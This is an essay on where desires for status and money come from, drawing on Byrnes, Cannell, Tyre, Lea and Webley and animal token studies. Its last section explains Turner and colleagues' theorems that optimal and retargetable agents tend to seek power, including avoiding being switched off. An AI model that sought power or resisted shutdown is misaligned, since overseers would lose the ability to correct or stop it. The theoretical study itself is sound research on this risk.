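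In later work, Byrnes treats the pleasure of feeling liked as one result of a broader mechanism he calls Approval Reward. Suppose a thirteen-year-old looks up to an older friend who skateboards. When she notices that the friend is pleased with her, her brain produces a reward, and when the friend seems displeased, it produces the opposite. These signals are stronger when she sees the other person as a friend and as important. General learning then attaches value to whatever she was doing or thinking at the time, so she skates more. Eventually, just imagining the friend's approval gives her a fainter version of the reward. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day without noticing.

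People can desire approval outside face-to-face encounters because they can imagine it. Someone who has learned to enjoy approval from friends can also enjoy it from strangers on the internet, even though genes specify nothing about the internet. Imagined approval also explains why people care about some people's opinions more than others'. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds. People also dislike the thought of disapproval, which may keep them from seeking power ruthlessly.

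A newborn has no concept of other people's opinions, so its brain needs some way to recognize approval before learning can extend that recognition. Byrnes thinks inherited responses to faces, voices and eye contact start this process. He places the mechanism in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has identified the groups of neurons he proposes, so this is still a hypothesis. It is attractive because it needs only a small amount of inherited machinery to produce desires for very different things.

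### Status as learned influence

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks that people inherit even less. In his view the desire for status grows out of a general drive for empowerment, or influence over the future. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a paper on how to give artificial agents a general-purpose goal, defines empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its senses. In symbols,

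E = max I(A; S),

where A stands for the agent's actions and S for what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) measures, in bits, how much the actions reveal about the later sensor readings, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If chance plays no part, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. A baby whose parents react identically to everything it does has zero bits of empowerment over them. If it can reliably bring about eight distinguishable reactions, it has three bits.

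Cannell thinks babies learn to control their limbs because their brains favour states in which they have more control and more options. In his account, the same learning process does not distinguish limbs from parents' beliefs and moods, since both are hidden causes that affect what happens next and that a child can learn to influence. Parents largely determine what a small child can have or do, so the child soon learns to influence what they think. The child then does the same with other people, and comes to value status without consciously reasoning that it will be useful.

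The account is simple, and it would also help to explain why people learn to value money so quickly. One of Byrnes's two main objections is that some people want status much more than others. He believes this difference depends on their genes and has little to do with intelligence or the family that raised them, which would be odd if people wanted status only because it is useful for most goals. Cannell replies that genes could affect general settings, such as how much a child values new information compared with keeping options open. A very curious child might then care less about status without inheriting anything specific to it. Heritability alone therefore can't settle whether people inherit a specific drive for status.

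Byrnes also argues that which things give an agent more options depends on the situations it will meet later. Lock picks, for example, may help in a city but not on a mountain. Newborn bats practise flapping and newborn humans don't, although flapping is of no immediate use to either, and he doubts that a newborn could work out which skill its species will need. Cannell answers that an agent only estimates its options from what it currently knows, and that bats and babies move differently because they have different limbs. Even if Cannell is right about movement, an estimate based on little knowledge is a weak reason to expect every child to develop the same strong interest in approval.

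Cannell's account is less able to explain why people care about admiration that brings no influence. People blush in front of strangers they will never meet again. They may also give away money to gain a good reputation, which reduces some of their options. Cannell can answer that people learned a general rule that others' opinions matter, and that the rule is too crude to handle exceptions. That is possible, but a rule that persists through so many exceptions produces much the same behavior as an inherited liking for approval.

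### Status as part of a plan

People can also seek status because they have worked out that it will help them get something else they want. A scientist who wants to cure a disease may seek a famous post because it brings funding and assistants. If a less famous post brought more of both, she would take that one. She has to want the cure, but she doesn't need an inherited or habitual liking for status.

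Scott Alexander's *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* gives an example of instinct and reasoning leading to different choices. Traditionally, young people care more about a partner's looks, while their parents care more about the partner's money and family. Alexander suggests that the young people rely on old inherited responses to signs of health and fertility. There is little sign that parents in other primate species help to choose mates, so humans may not have had time to evolve good instincts for choosing a child's partner. Parents would then have only a vague wish for their children and grandchildren to do well, and would have to reason about how to achieve it using things they understand, such as social rank or a $20,000 difference in salary between two potential sons-in-law.

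The suggestion is speculative, and there are other explanations. For example, a rich son-in-law could help all of the parents' grandchildren, not only his own children, and the parents may enjoy the prestige of a good match themselves. But they plausibly think of money and rank partly as means, because most of them can say what they expect the money to do for their child.

Alexander also describes a rare condition called Ondine's curse, in which people lose the automatic drive to breathe. A patient who understands the need for oxygen can breathe deliberately while awake, but not while asleep. People who wanted status only as part of a plan should likewise stop caring about it when they weren't thinking about the plan. Yet an insult can upset people even when it doesn't affect any plan of theirs. Byrnes similarly observes that people who enjoy admiration are not usually thinking about its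 long-term benefits, and he concludes that feeling admired must be rewarding in itself. This shows that the reward doesn't depend on a conscious plan, so planning can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that the reward is innate, because a learned value could also produce immediate pleasure.

### Did evolution align people to status?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to want what its designers intended. Writers on alignment often say that evolution failed to align people to fitness, usually citing contraception as evidence. Eli Tyre challenged part of this argument in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*.

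Tyre observes that the signs of status vary enormously, from money and military success to technical skill and, among academics, high citation scores. People learn which signs count where they live, and some follow career plans for decades to acquire them. People also seek prestige on internet forums, where members have reputations but never see one another's faces. Their distant ancestors had no such careers or forums, so the motive seems to have survived a great change in circumstances, while sexual desire no longer leads reliably to children. Tyre guesses that a concept of status was either more useful to ancestors than a concept of fitness or easier for genes to encode.

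Tyre contrasted status with what men find attractive in women. Men respond to simple sensory features, such as smooth skin, and learning that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. Tyre could not write a similar list of the sights and sounds that people want when they want status. He took this as a sign that evolution had connected human planning to an abstract concept.

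Byrnes doubts that people need a general concept of status to seek it. In his example, a boy named Bob wants to sit at the popular table at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of becoming a film star. An observer could call both desires status seeking, but Bob may never have noticed that they have anything in common, and the same idea need not be active in his brain both times. In each case he imagines a particular future, and an older part of the brain marks that future as desirable. Similarly, a person could competently plan to eat meat one day and vegetables another without having a general concept of eating.

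Tyre replied that many people move towards prestige even when it takes very different forms, which suggests that some implicit concept is guiding their plans. Byrnes's position is stronger, since a common reward could produce the same pattern. But the two views lead to different expectations about Bob. If he wants status itself, he should be fairly content with an equally admired career in surgery after failing as an actor, but if he wants particular things that each promise approval, he may still long to be a film star.

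The survey by Durkee and colleagues is also relevant, although they didn't design it to answer this question. People who can say how forty unrelated things would affect their status clearly have some concept of it. But having the concept doesn't mean that it guides what they want, and the link between wanting status and judging it accurately was small. The small link is at most weak evidence for Byrnes's view, because the Americans agreed so closely that there was little variation in accuracy for motivation to explain.

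### Is status defined after the fact?

Tyre worried that he might be defining "status" as whatever humans turned out to pursue. One reader pointed out that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but that learning this hadn't led him to look for chances to be groomed. If humans had evolved to pursue slightly different things, he argued, "human status" would now mean those things. If so, it's no surprise that people are good at pursuing status.

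The wish for status can also be defined so loosely that it explains any behavior. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he wants to improve his standing among them, and if he works late instead, we can say he wants a promotion. Defenders of the concept are right that it still makes some predictions, since most things a person could do on a given evening would not improve anyone's opinion of them, but those predictions are modest.

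Anderson and colleagues define status more strictly, as respect and deference, which researchers can measure without first finding out what people pursue. By that definition, someone who spends hundreds of hours improving a video-game character that no one else will see is not gaining status, and neither is someone who merely follows a celebrity. Because the definition excludes many human pursuits, the claim that people seek status could turn out to be false. Tyre's success story also becomes less striking, since some of the behaviour that made people seem so devoted to status no longer counts.

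Another objection is that "aligned" is the wrong word, since selection favoured whatever led to more descendants and nothing suggests that status was its target. If a developer trained an AI system to do one thing and it came to want another, its skill at pursuing the unintended goal would hardly make the training a success. This objection is right about alignment, but it doesn't change the fact that impressed Tyre, which is that people can want something whose outward signs keep changing.

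Tyre later wrote that his essay was bad and had deserved much of the criticism, and he narrowed its argument. Some people had said that evolution failed to make humans want fitness because it can only give animals preferences for things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. Tyre now claimed only that status is a counterexample to this explanation. He said that evolution had not aligned humans to fitness, and that his argument did not show that aligning AI would be easy.

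The restated claim is much easier to defend. Byrnes accepts that people desire something they can't directly sense, but he thinks this depends on a mechanism that works only for certain social things. People use the same concept of happiness for themselves and for others, so an inherited reward can respond to someone else's feelings. Those feelings show in faces and voices every day, whereas fitness, as Tooby and Cosmides argued, has no such visible sign when a person acts. So even if evolution could make people care about something as abstract as admiration, it may not have been able to make them care about fitness.

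### Four things that "having a goal" can mean

In the discussion of Tyre's essay, a commenter argued that he had conflated four features of motivation. Model-based motivation depends on a person's beliefs about the world, not only on direct sensory rewards. Explicit long-term planning means being aware of a goal and following plans for it over months or years. Unified purpose means that a person's motives and actions in some area of life all serve one end, even in different settings. A precisely targeted goal matches something that can be defined without reference to what people pursue, such as biological fitness.

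Human status seeking clearly involves model-based motivation. A person can feel proud of what absent readers think of her, and that pride depends entirely on her beliefs about them. This dependence on beliefs best supports Tyre's restated claim. But sexual and family motives also depend on beliefs, so his contrast between sex and status was too sharp. People try to look attractive in ways they expect a possible partner to like, and some plan for years around having children.

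There is also good evidence that at least some people plan for the long term. Medical students and junior army officers put up with years of low rank on the way to a respected position. They usually have several motives, including money and an interest in the work, so it is hard to tell how much of their planning is for status. Most concern about status is probably much less deliberate.

The evidence that people pursue status as a single, unified goal is weak. A person may neglect a career to become the best player in an obscure game, and a teenager may lower her standing with teachers to raise it with friends. Someone who wanted as much status as possible overall would have to weigh these audiences against each other, and people don't often seem to do that. The commenter thought a small fraction of people might pursue status as a more unified goal. The survey by Pick and colleagues also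 suggests that status is one concern among many.

Nobody has shown that people aim at a precisely specified form of status. To test this, researchers would have to define that form exactly and then check whether people still pursued it when it was separated from things that usually accompany it, such as affection or attention. Anderson and colleagues' definition is a starting point, but their evidence doesn't separate status from these other things well enough for this test.

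Byrnes's account fits this mixture best. If people inherit a liking for approval from those they care about, they should respond to beliefs about absent people and sometimes make long plans, without aiming at total status across all audiences. Dedicated adaptations for rank could produce the same mixture, and may exist alongside simpler rewards like approval, particularly for dominance. Cannell's account has more trouble explaining why people don't aim at total status, because it implies that they should be willing to give up influence with one audience for greater influence with another.

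### What would tell the accounts apart

The ideal test of whether a desire is inherited would look for it in someone who had never had a chance to learn it. Byrnes mentions baby mice that run from a bird-like object overhead the first time they see one, so they can't have learned this from experience. No such test is available for status, because parents usually give approval along with food and comfort from birth. By the time a child can show an interest in admiration, it has had plenty of chances to learn that admiration is useful.

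Researchers could instead remove the benefits of status and see how long the desire for it lasts. For example, strangers could rate one another anonymously every week, with no money at stake and no chance of meeting later. People who seek status only as part of a plan should lose interest as soon as they understand the rules. People who learned to value status because it brings influence should lose interest over many weeks, as they find that the ratings lead to nothing. An inherited liking for approval should persist for as long as the ratings seem to express what real people think. A single session couldn't distinguish a learned preference from an inherited one, so the experiment would have to last for months.

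Another experiment could separate the wish for admiration from the wish for influence. Participants might choose between secretly making a group's decisions while someone else takes the credit, and getting the credit for decisions they didn't control. Cannell's account suggests that people should generally prefer secret control, provided that the credit couldn't bring them influence later. Byrnes's suggests that many would prefer the credit. If people seek status as part of a plan, their choice would depend on what they wanted, so varying the prize should change it.

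Dedicated adaptations are harder to distinguish from a simple liking for approval. Durkee and colleagues suggest experiments in which people learn what brings status in unfamiliar social settings. Researchers could invent some groups that admire generosity and others that admire laziness, with equally clear signs of approval in both. If people have inborn estimates of what raises status, they should learn faster that a group admires generosity than that it admires laziness. Adults' experience could produce the same result, so finding it in young children would be stronger evidence, especially if it appeared in cultures with very different standards.

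Twin studies could test Cannell's reply about heritability. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers would have to measure each twin's desire for admiration, along with their curiosity and desire for control in non-social tasks such as puzzles. If identical twins were still more alike than fraternal twins in their desire for admiration after accounting for those two general traits, the traits could not fully explain why that desire is heritable.

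## How does money come to be wanted when no ancestor used it?

People's ancestors competed for rank long before they were human, so it is hard to say how much of the desire for status is inherited. It is clearer that people didn't inherit a specific desire for money. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006) point out that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to evolve a desire for it. People who grew up without money also start using it quickly when they move to a society that has it. Even if wealth in land or cattle once brought men more children, selection can't have given anyone a desire for banknotes in particular. Yet many people want a great deal of money, which is about as general a means to other ends as they have.

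The psychologist Adrian Furnham, one of more than twenty commentators whose replies appeared with the article, questions whether money is such a strong motive. He notes that research on work has found it to be an overrated incentive, which prevents dissatisfaction more than it creates satisfaction. Many people also associate money with worry, but that hardly shows they don't want it, since people who are short of food worry about food. Lea and Webley answer Furnham with a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They managed about 45 seconds, then about 75 when he urged them on (and hypnotised some of them), and about 110 when he held out a five-dollar bill that they would win by beating their record. The offer may have worked partly as a challenge.

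### A tool or a drug

The obvious explanation is that people want money for what it buys. Lea and Webley call this the tool theory. On this view, money is purely an instrumental goal, and we can fully explain why people want it by explaining why they want food, shelter and admiration, and how money gets them these things.

Lea and Webley think this explanation is true but incomplete, so they add a drug theory. By "drug" they mean anything that motivates an animal by imitating something useful without supplying the benefit. Saccharin is one example. Another is a striped knitting needle that resembles a parent's bill, because herring gull chicks will beg for food from it. Lea and Webley call an erotic story a "cognitive drug" because it arouses only readers who understand the words, and they put money in the same class.

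A drug in this sense needs an older motive to act on, and Lea and Webley propose two. One is a liking for trade. People who exchanged favours with strangers would have had more allies, so selection may have made exchange enjoyable in itself, and money could give people that enjoyment even when they have no worthwhile exchange to make. The other is the pleasure children take in handling small objects, which include coins. Lea and Webley admit this is the most speculative part of their theory. People in much of the world now pay by card or phone and seem as interested in money as ever, so the feel of coins probably matters little.

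Lea and Webley offer varied evidence that the tool theory is incomplete. One example is money illusion, the tendency to respond to the number on a wage or price rather than to what the money will buy. In the United States, the real value of child support payments gradually fell, partly because judges, lawyers and parents thought in dollar amounts. But people may use the dollar amount simply because adjusting for inflation is tiresome. Another example is that young British adults think it wrong to give their mothers money as a present, but find a book token with a printed price much more acceptable. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, it would be the best present, because the mother could buy exactly what she wanted. The psychologist David Booth's simpler explanation is that a gift of money suggests the giver hasn't thought about the recipient.

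Arthur Markman and colleagues describe a more telling experiment in their commentary. The experimenters approached German students who smoked at the end of a long lecture. Half stayed in the room and drank coffee, which made them want a cigarette, while the other half drank their coffee outside and smoked. The students could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others. Students who had just smoked bought a fair number of tickets for the cash, but those who craved a cigarette rarely did. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy the craving, and the cash would have bought the cigarettes. If the students had treated money as a means to whatever they wanted, craving a cigarette would not have made them less interested in it. This is good evidence that people don't always think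 of money as a general tool, but it is odd evidence that money acts like a drug, since the craving made students want money less.

The commentators' most damaging criticism is that the word "drug" is too broad. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett observe that most human sex is recreational and that people in rich countries eat far more than they need, so sex and food would count as drugs too. Even alcohol could count as a tool, because drinking in bars often leads eventually to having children. They add that true misers, who hoard money for its own sake rather than for security or status, are extremely rare. They think brains are good at learning to compare all sorts of rewards, so it would be surprising if people didn't learn to want money.

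Other commentators accept that money draws on older motives but propose different ones. Booth and the semiotician Paul Bouissac both suggest hoarding. Many animals store more food than they need, and laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cites patients with damage to the front of the brain who compulsively collect things, which suggests that people have a broad urge to collect that this region normally suppresses. Kevin Kniffin suggests status, since athletes who already earn millions fight for contracts that put them above their rivals. Siegfried Dewitte suggests a desire not to depend on others. Lea and Webley reply that they still prefer trade and play as explanations, but that other instincts may also contribute. Their reply is reasonable, but a theory that allows any instinct as an explanation is hard to refute. Hoarding seems the best explanation for misers, and status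 for athletes, but neither is needed to explain why an ordinary person is pleased to find a banknote.

Russell Belk, who studies consumers, thinks that the search for instincts is a mistake and that people learn to want money as they learn manners. Lea and Webley reply that people would then care about the two to a similar degree, but that they care more about money. Lea and Webley overlook that money, unlike manners, reliably gets people other things they want. The question is whether that difference is enough for learning alone to explain why people want money.

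### What animals will do for tokens

Long before 2006, psychologists had explained the desire for money by describing money as a conditioned reinforcer, something that becomes rewarding because it has regularly led to other rewards. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, argued that money's appeal doesn't depend on any single need because money has led to many different rewards. A person who has just eaten loses interest in food but still wants money. Similarly, in a small experiment, two children with developmental disabilities worked less hard to earn snacks when they could eat snacks beforehand, but no less hard to earn tokens.

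The classic demonstrations used chimpanzees. According to a 1947 article in Natural History, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale's primate laboratories to get food by putting tokens into a slot machine. Wolfe (1936) and J. T. Cowles (1937) then found that chimpanzees would work and learn for tokens, which they couldn't eat, as they did for food. The chimpanzees also came to prefer tokens that the machine accepted to tokens that it didn't. Summing up this work and a later study, Brosnan and de Waal (2005) write that chimpanzees can relate the value of a food to a token and respond to the two in similar ways.

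Monkeys can also learn to trade tokens for food. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys*, researchers taught five capuchins that green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks each stood for a different food. The experimenter put tokens of one kind in the monkey's compartment and held out a hand. The monkey got the matching food only if it placed a token in the hand. Bartering can also spread without laboratory training. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* describes free-ranging long-tailed macaques that steal objects and exchange them for food.

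These animals don't seem to understand tokens as people understand money. Capuchins judge quantities less well when choosing between tokens than when choosing between foods. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* mentions experiments in which monkeys failed to plan how to use their tokens for the largest reward. If animals that plan so poorly will still work for tokens, then planning isn't necessary for wanting a means to a reward.

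It is less clear whether tokens keep their value once they buy nothing. The chimpanzees preferred tokens that worked, which suggests that a token's appeal depended on what they could get for it. But Trader, the monkey in the 1947 article, occasionally handed over green chips, which bought bread he disliked and wouldn't eat, and yellow chips, which bought nothing. He usually did this after eating a lot of his favourite food. The writer joked that Trader enjoyed making a deal, and Lea and Webley seriously propose a similar idea, an instinct for trading.

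In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, birds that had run out of tokens sometimes pushed other objects through the wire mesh to the experimenter, although this never brought them food. Some researchers who saw ravens and capuchins do the same concluded that the animals liked exchanging for its own sake. The crow and magpie study suggests, more simply, that the birds had linked food with handing something over and paid little attention to what it was. Under either explanation, the animals kept a habit of exchanging rather than a love of tokens.

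Paul Romanowich and colleagues argue in their commentary that worthless tokens usually lose their influence quickly, and that human money is no different. They include a photograph of a German woman lighting a fire with banknotes after the First World War. Lea and Webley agree that people drop a collapsing currency very quickly, though they mention anecdotes of people clinging to obsolete money. This speed suggests that people don't learn only from failed purchases, since someone who hears that a currency is worthless can stop wanting it without trying to spend it.

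### How a token acquires value

A simple rule from the study of learning shows how a token could become attractive step by step:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the learner's current estimate of how good a situation is, such as holding a token. The reward it receives on leaving that situation is r, and V′ is its estimate of how good the next situation is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience changes the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things turned out than the learner expected.

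Suppose a token always yields a reward of 1, nothing follows the reward (so V′ = 0), and α = 0.5. A learner that has never used a token starts with V = 0. After the first exchange, V is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After the second it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after the third it is 0.875. Each exchange halves the gap between V and 1, so V approaches 1.

The rule also passes value back to earlier steps. Suppose the learner must pull a lever to get the token, pulling it brings no food directly, and γ = 0.9. On the first trial the token has no value, so the lever gains none. On the second trial the token is worth 0.5, and the lever's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third it reaches 0.45. The learner comes to value the lever because it leads to something the learner already values, without having to picture the food and reason backwards.

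Dopamine-releasing brain cells behave somewhat like this. Sanjay Chandrasekharan describes findings that they respond at first to a reward itself and then, as an animal learns, to whatever predicts the reward. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe suggest that this kind of learning could be the basis of money's drug-like pull, while a separate goal-directed system, largely in the prefrontal cortex, supports its use as a tool. Other commentators point out that a conditioned reinforcer can be described as either a drug or a tool, since it has a pull of its own but only because of what it predicts.

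In the equation, the token has a high value V, but the reward r comes from the food. If the machine breaks and the learner keeps trying it, the token's value falls from 0.875 to about 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. Even a token that the learner merely keeps should slowly lose its appeal. If each moment of holding it brings no reward and leads only to another such moment, its value shrinks by 5 per cent per step with the numbers above. So this rule explains why people are pleased to get money, but on its own it doesn't explain a miser who never spends any.

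A miser might get some small reward from the hoard itself, such as a feeling of safety, the imagined envy of neighbours or the pleasure of collecting. With γ = 0.9, a reward of only 0.1 at every step would keep the value of holding the money at 1 indefinitely. Something like the drug theory is still useful here. People learn to value money mostly for what it buys, but a modest contribution from older motives could keep some of them attached to money they will never use.

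### Earning more than one can use

If people come to value money beyond its use, some of them should keep earning after they have enough. This is hard to test in ordinary life, because nobody knows how long they will live, what illnesses they will have or how much their children will need. Christopher Hsee, Jiao Zhang, Cindy Cai and Shirley Zhang designed the experiments in *Overearning* (2013) to remove these reasons to keep earning. If people still earned too much, the researchers could conclude that overearning was real, according to *Why You're Working Too Hard*, an article from Hsee's business school, Chicago Booth.

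In one experiment, participants earned chocolates by listening to white noise. High earners had to listen fewer times for each chocolate than low earners. Everyone knew that they would have five minutes to earn chocolates, then five minutes to eat them, and that they would forfeit any left over. High earners predicted that they could eat 3.75 chocolates on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate less than half of them, according to second-hand figures in *Mindless accumulation*, a thread on a forum about early retirement. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they feel tired, not until they have enough, even when this makes them less happy.

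A blog post from the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, *overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, objects that the researchers drew far too broad a conclusion from a narrow and artificial task. The objection has some merit. Participants may have been unsure how many chocolates they would want, and earning extra meant only a few more minutes of noise. They may also have thought the experimenter wanted them to earn, or had nothing better to do. The surplus was so large that caution probably doesn't explain all of it, but a five-minute laboratory task is very different from a career.

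More importantly, participants earned chocolate rather than money. The chocolate was the final reward, and no one could save or trade it, so the results don't show that participants had come to love a means for its own sake. They are better evidence for a heuristic about when to stop working. If a day's work brings in barely enough, working until tired is a sensible rule, and it fails only when earning becomes easy. A person who followed it could accumulate a fortune without caring much about money.

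Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace reason that if money has a drug-like pull, people should overvalue things that resemble money but buy less, such as frequent-flyer miles. They cite a British study in which people were willing to pay about £23 for 100 air miles apparently worth £7 to £12. New Zealanders would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points, although the flights those points bought would have cost about NZ$12.50. Kemp and Grace say that nobody had tested the idea rigorously. People may not know what a point is worth, since airlines don't make it easy to work out.

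Kemp and Grace also offer an explanation for why some people work far more than they need to. Dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock keep jumping long after the experimenter has switched the shocks off, because they never stay long enough to find out that nothing would happen. Someone who works to escape poverty may likewise never discover that the danger has passed. This explanation seems more plausible for many overworked people than a love of money. It also suggests that learned behaviour can outlast its usefulness when it keeps the learner from noticing that circumstances have changed.

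### Why money attracts people so widely

Money attracts people in so many situations because others will accept it for nearly anything. Learning alone would not make it such a general motive, since a chimpanzee whose tokens buy only grapes learns to want something useful only for getting grapes. People accept money because they expect others to accept it too, and governments strengthen this expectation by requiring people to pay taxes in the national currency. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, many Russian businesses went back to barter, whereas people in central Europe used the dollars and Deutschmarks available to them.

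The history of money fits this mixture of learning and institutions. Many societies had no money before they met others that did, and Lea and Webley report that people probably invented it independently fewer than twenty times. Yet societies that encounter money usually adopt it, and Lea and Webley know of none that gave it up. They take this as a sign that money suits human nature. But societies may adopt money only because it is very useful once enough people accept it, and inventing it may be rare because the first person to think of it has nobody to trade it with. If people had a strong inherited readiness for money, we might expect them to have invented it more often.

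People inherited a liking for the things money can lead to, such as food, comfort and admiration. Through learning, a coin can come to feel valuable because it leads to these rewards, but the learning has to start from something that already feels good. In a society where money leads to most of these rewards, a person can come to want it within a few years of childhood, without planning and without any selection for wanting it. The person may then want money with no particular purchase in mind. Adults also plan how to earn and spend, so the learned attraction and the planning usually work together, and the two are hard to distinguish while money still buys things.

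Before money existed, the closest thing to it was probably other people's goodwill, which children could have learned to value in the same way. Because people can learn to want money, it is more plausible that the desire for status is also largely learned, although this doesn't rule out an inherited desire.

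## Do the arguments for instrumental convergence apply to a mind made of heuristics?

A person can come to want money through learning alone, without working out that it will be useful. But Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence starts with an agent that has a goal and reasons about how to reach it. If that reasoning is essential, the thesis may explain little about people, who often act on inherited tastes, learned values and rules of thumb. Researchers have since formalized parts of the thesis mathematically, and some of their results don't require the agent to reason.

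### What is best for most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a standard model called a Markov decision process. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action takes the agent to another state, and chance may affect which one. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for picking actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, after discounting later rewards by a factor γ, as in the rule for tokens.

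Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the agent's current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward it can expect to collect from there, including R(s). The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

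They also had to define "most goals" precisely. They take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of these rearrangements favour one action over another. Suppose that one action gives the agent a copy of every option it would have after a second action, and perhaps more, and that the agent can reach each set of options only through the corresponding action. Then at least as many rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. This holds for any starting reward function, however much the agent discounts the future.

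A further theorem shows that, for most reward functions, agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of final states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a nearby ghost can reach only one final state, "game over", while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions also favour avoiding being switched off, if that is a state the agent can never leave.

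The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated tasks. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across reward functions, so a few with a lot to gain can raise it.

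But the proofs don't depend on how an agent arrives at its policy. An optimal policy could be a long list of instructions, with no desire for power behind it. The proofs would also cover a mind made of heuristics if its heuristics produced optimal behaviour, but heuristics rarely do.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. Suppose that one set of outcomes, B, is larger than another set, A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged into one that makes it favour B. If each setting that favours A has n such rearrangements, and these are all different, then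 at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

In a simplified Pac-Man, the only outcomes are dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. One agent assigns these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the one with the highest value. Dying gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent survives in the other four. A second agent picks an outcome at random, and also survives two times in three. A third ignores the outcomes and follows a dial with six settings. It dies on one setting and survives on the other five. All three procedures are retargetable. A "stubborn" agent that chooses death on every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

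The random agent "tends to seek power" in this sense even though it has no interest in staying alive. It usually survives, but only because two of the three outcomes leave it alive. The result assumes almost nothing about motives, which makes it very general but also means it can't show that an agent has any particular motive.

An evolved mind made of specialized parts can be like the stubborn agent in some respects and retargetable in others. A taste for sugar is fairly stubborn, since it hardly changes with what a person needs. Learned values are much easier to redirect. A child who grows up where cattle bring respect will probably want cattle, and the same child elsewhere might want a degree. So the theorem gives most reason to expect broad, power-like pursuits where people learn what to want.

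For AI systems, Turner and Tadepalli apply the retargetability condition to the training process rather than to the finished agent. Developers want a process that can produce agents for many different tasks, which makes it retargetable almost by definition. The theorem would then concern what most versions of the training would produce, and any single trained agent might still not be retargetable.

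### One outcome or three

A small example shows how planning and simple learning can produce the same preference. An agent can first go left to outcome A, where it stays, or right to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D.

A planner knows this layout and heads for the outcome it ranks first. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes, and each outcome comes first in six of them. If every ranking is equally likely, the planner goes to the hub three times in four (18 of the 24 rankings) and left to A otherwise. This three-to-one ratio matches Turner and Tadepalli's theorem with n = 3, since swapping A with B, C or D turns each ranking that puts A first into three that put B, C or D first.

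Now take a learner without foresight. On each trial an experimenter picks one of the four outcomes at random as the target, but the learner sees the target only after its first move. If it can still get there, it does so and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing. Going right succeeds three times in four, and going left succeeds once in four. The rule that gives a token its value works here too, in a shorter form because nothing follows the reward:

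V ← V + α(r − V)

After many tries at each move, V is about 0.75 for going right and 0.25 for going left. A learner that mostly repeats the move with the higher value will nearly always go to the hub, although it does not represent the fact that the hub gives it more options.

The learner goes to the hub more consistently than the planner because the planner knows its target before it moves. A planner that had to move first would always choose the hub too. The hub is valuable to that planner and to the learner because neither knows what it will need next. It is valuable for many purposes only when the targets vary. If the experimenter always chose D, the learner would still go right, but only as the first step toward D. If the target were always A, it would learn to go left.

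Human ancestors also had to act before they knew what they would need. Their next problem might be an illness, a feud or a failed hunt, and allies could help with any of these. Selection or learning could therefore have made people value allies and good standing in general, even if nobody planned that far ahead.

Next, suppose someone locks all three doors beyond the hub. A planner who knows this stops going right immediately, since a one-in-four chance of success on the left is better than none. The learner has to discover the change through failed trips. If α = 0.1, each failed trip reduces the learner's value for going right by a tenth, from 0.75 to 0.675, then to about 0.61. After ten failed trips it is 0.26, still slightly above the value for going left. It falls below that value, to 0.24, after the eleventh. With α = 0.01, the switch would take 110 trips.

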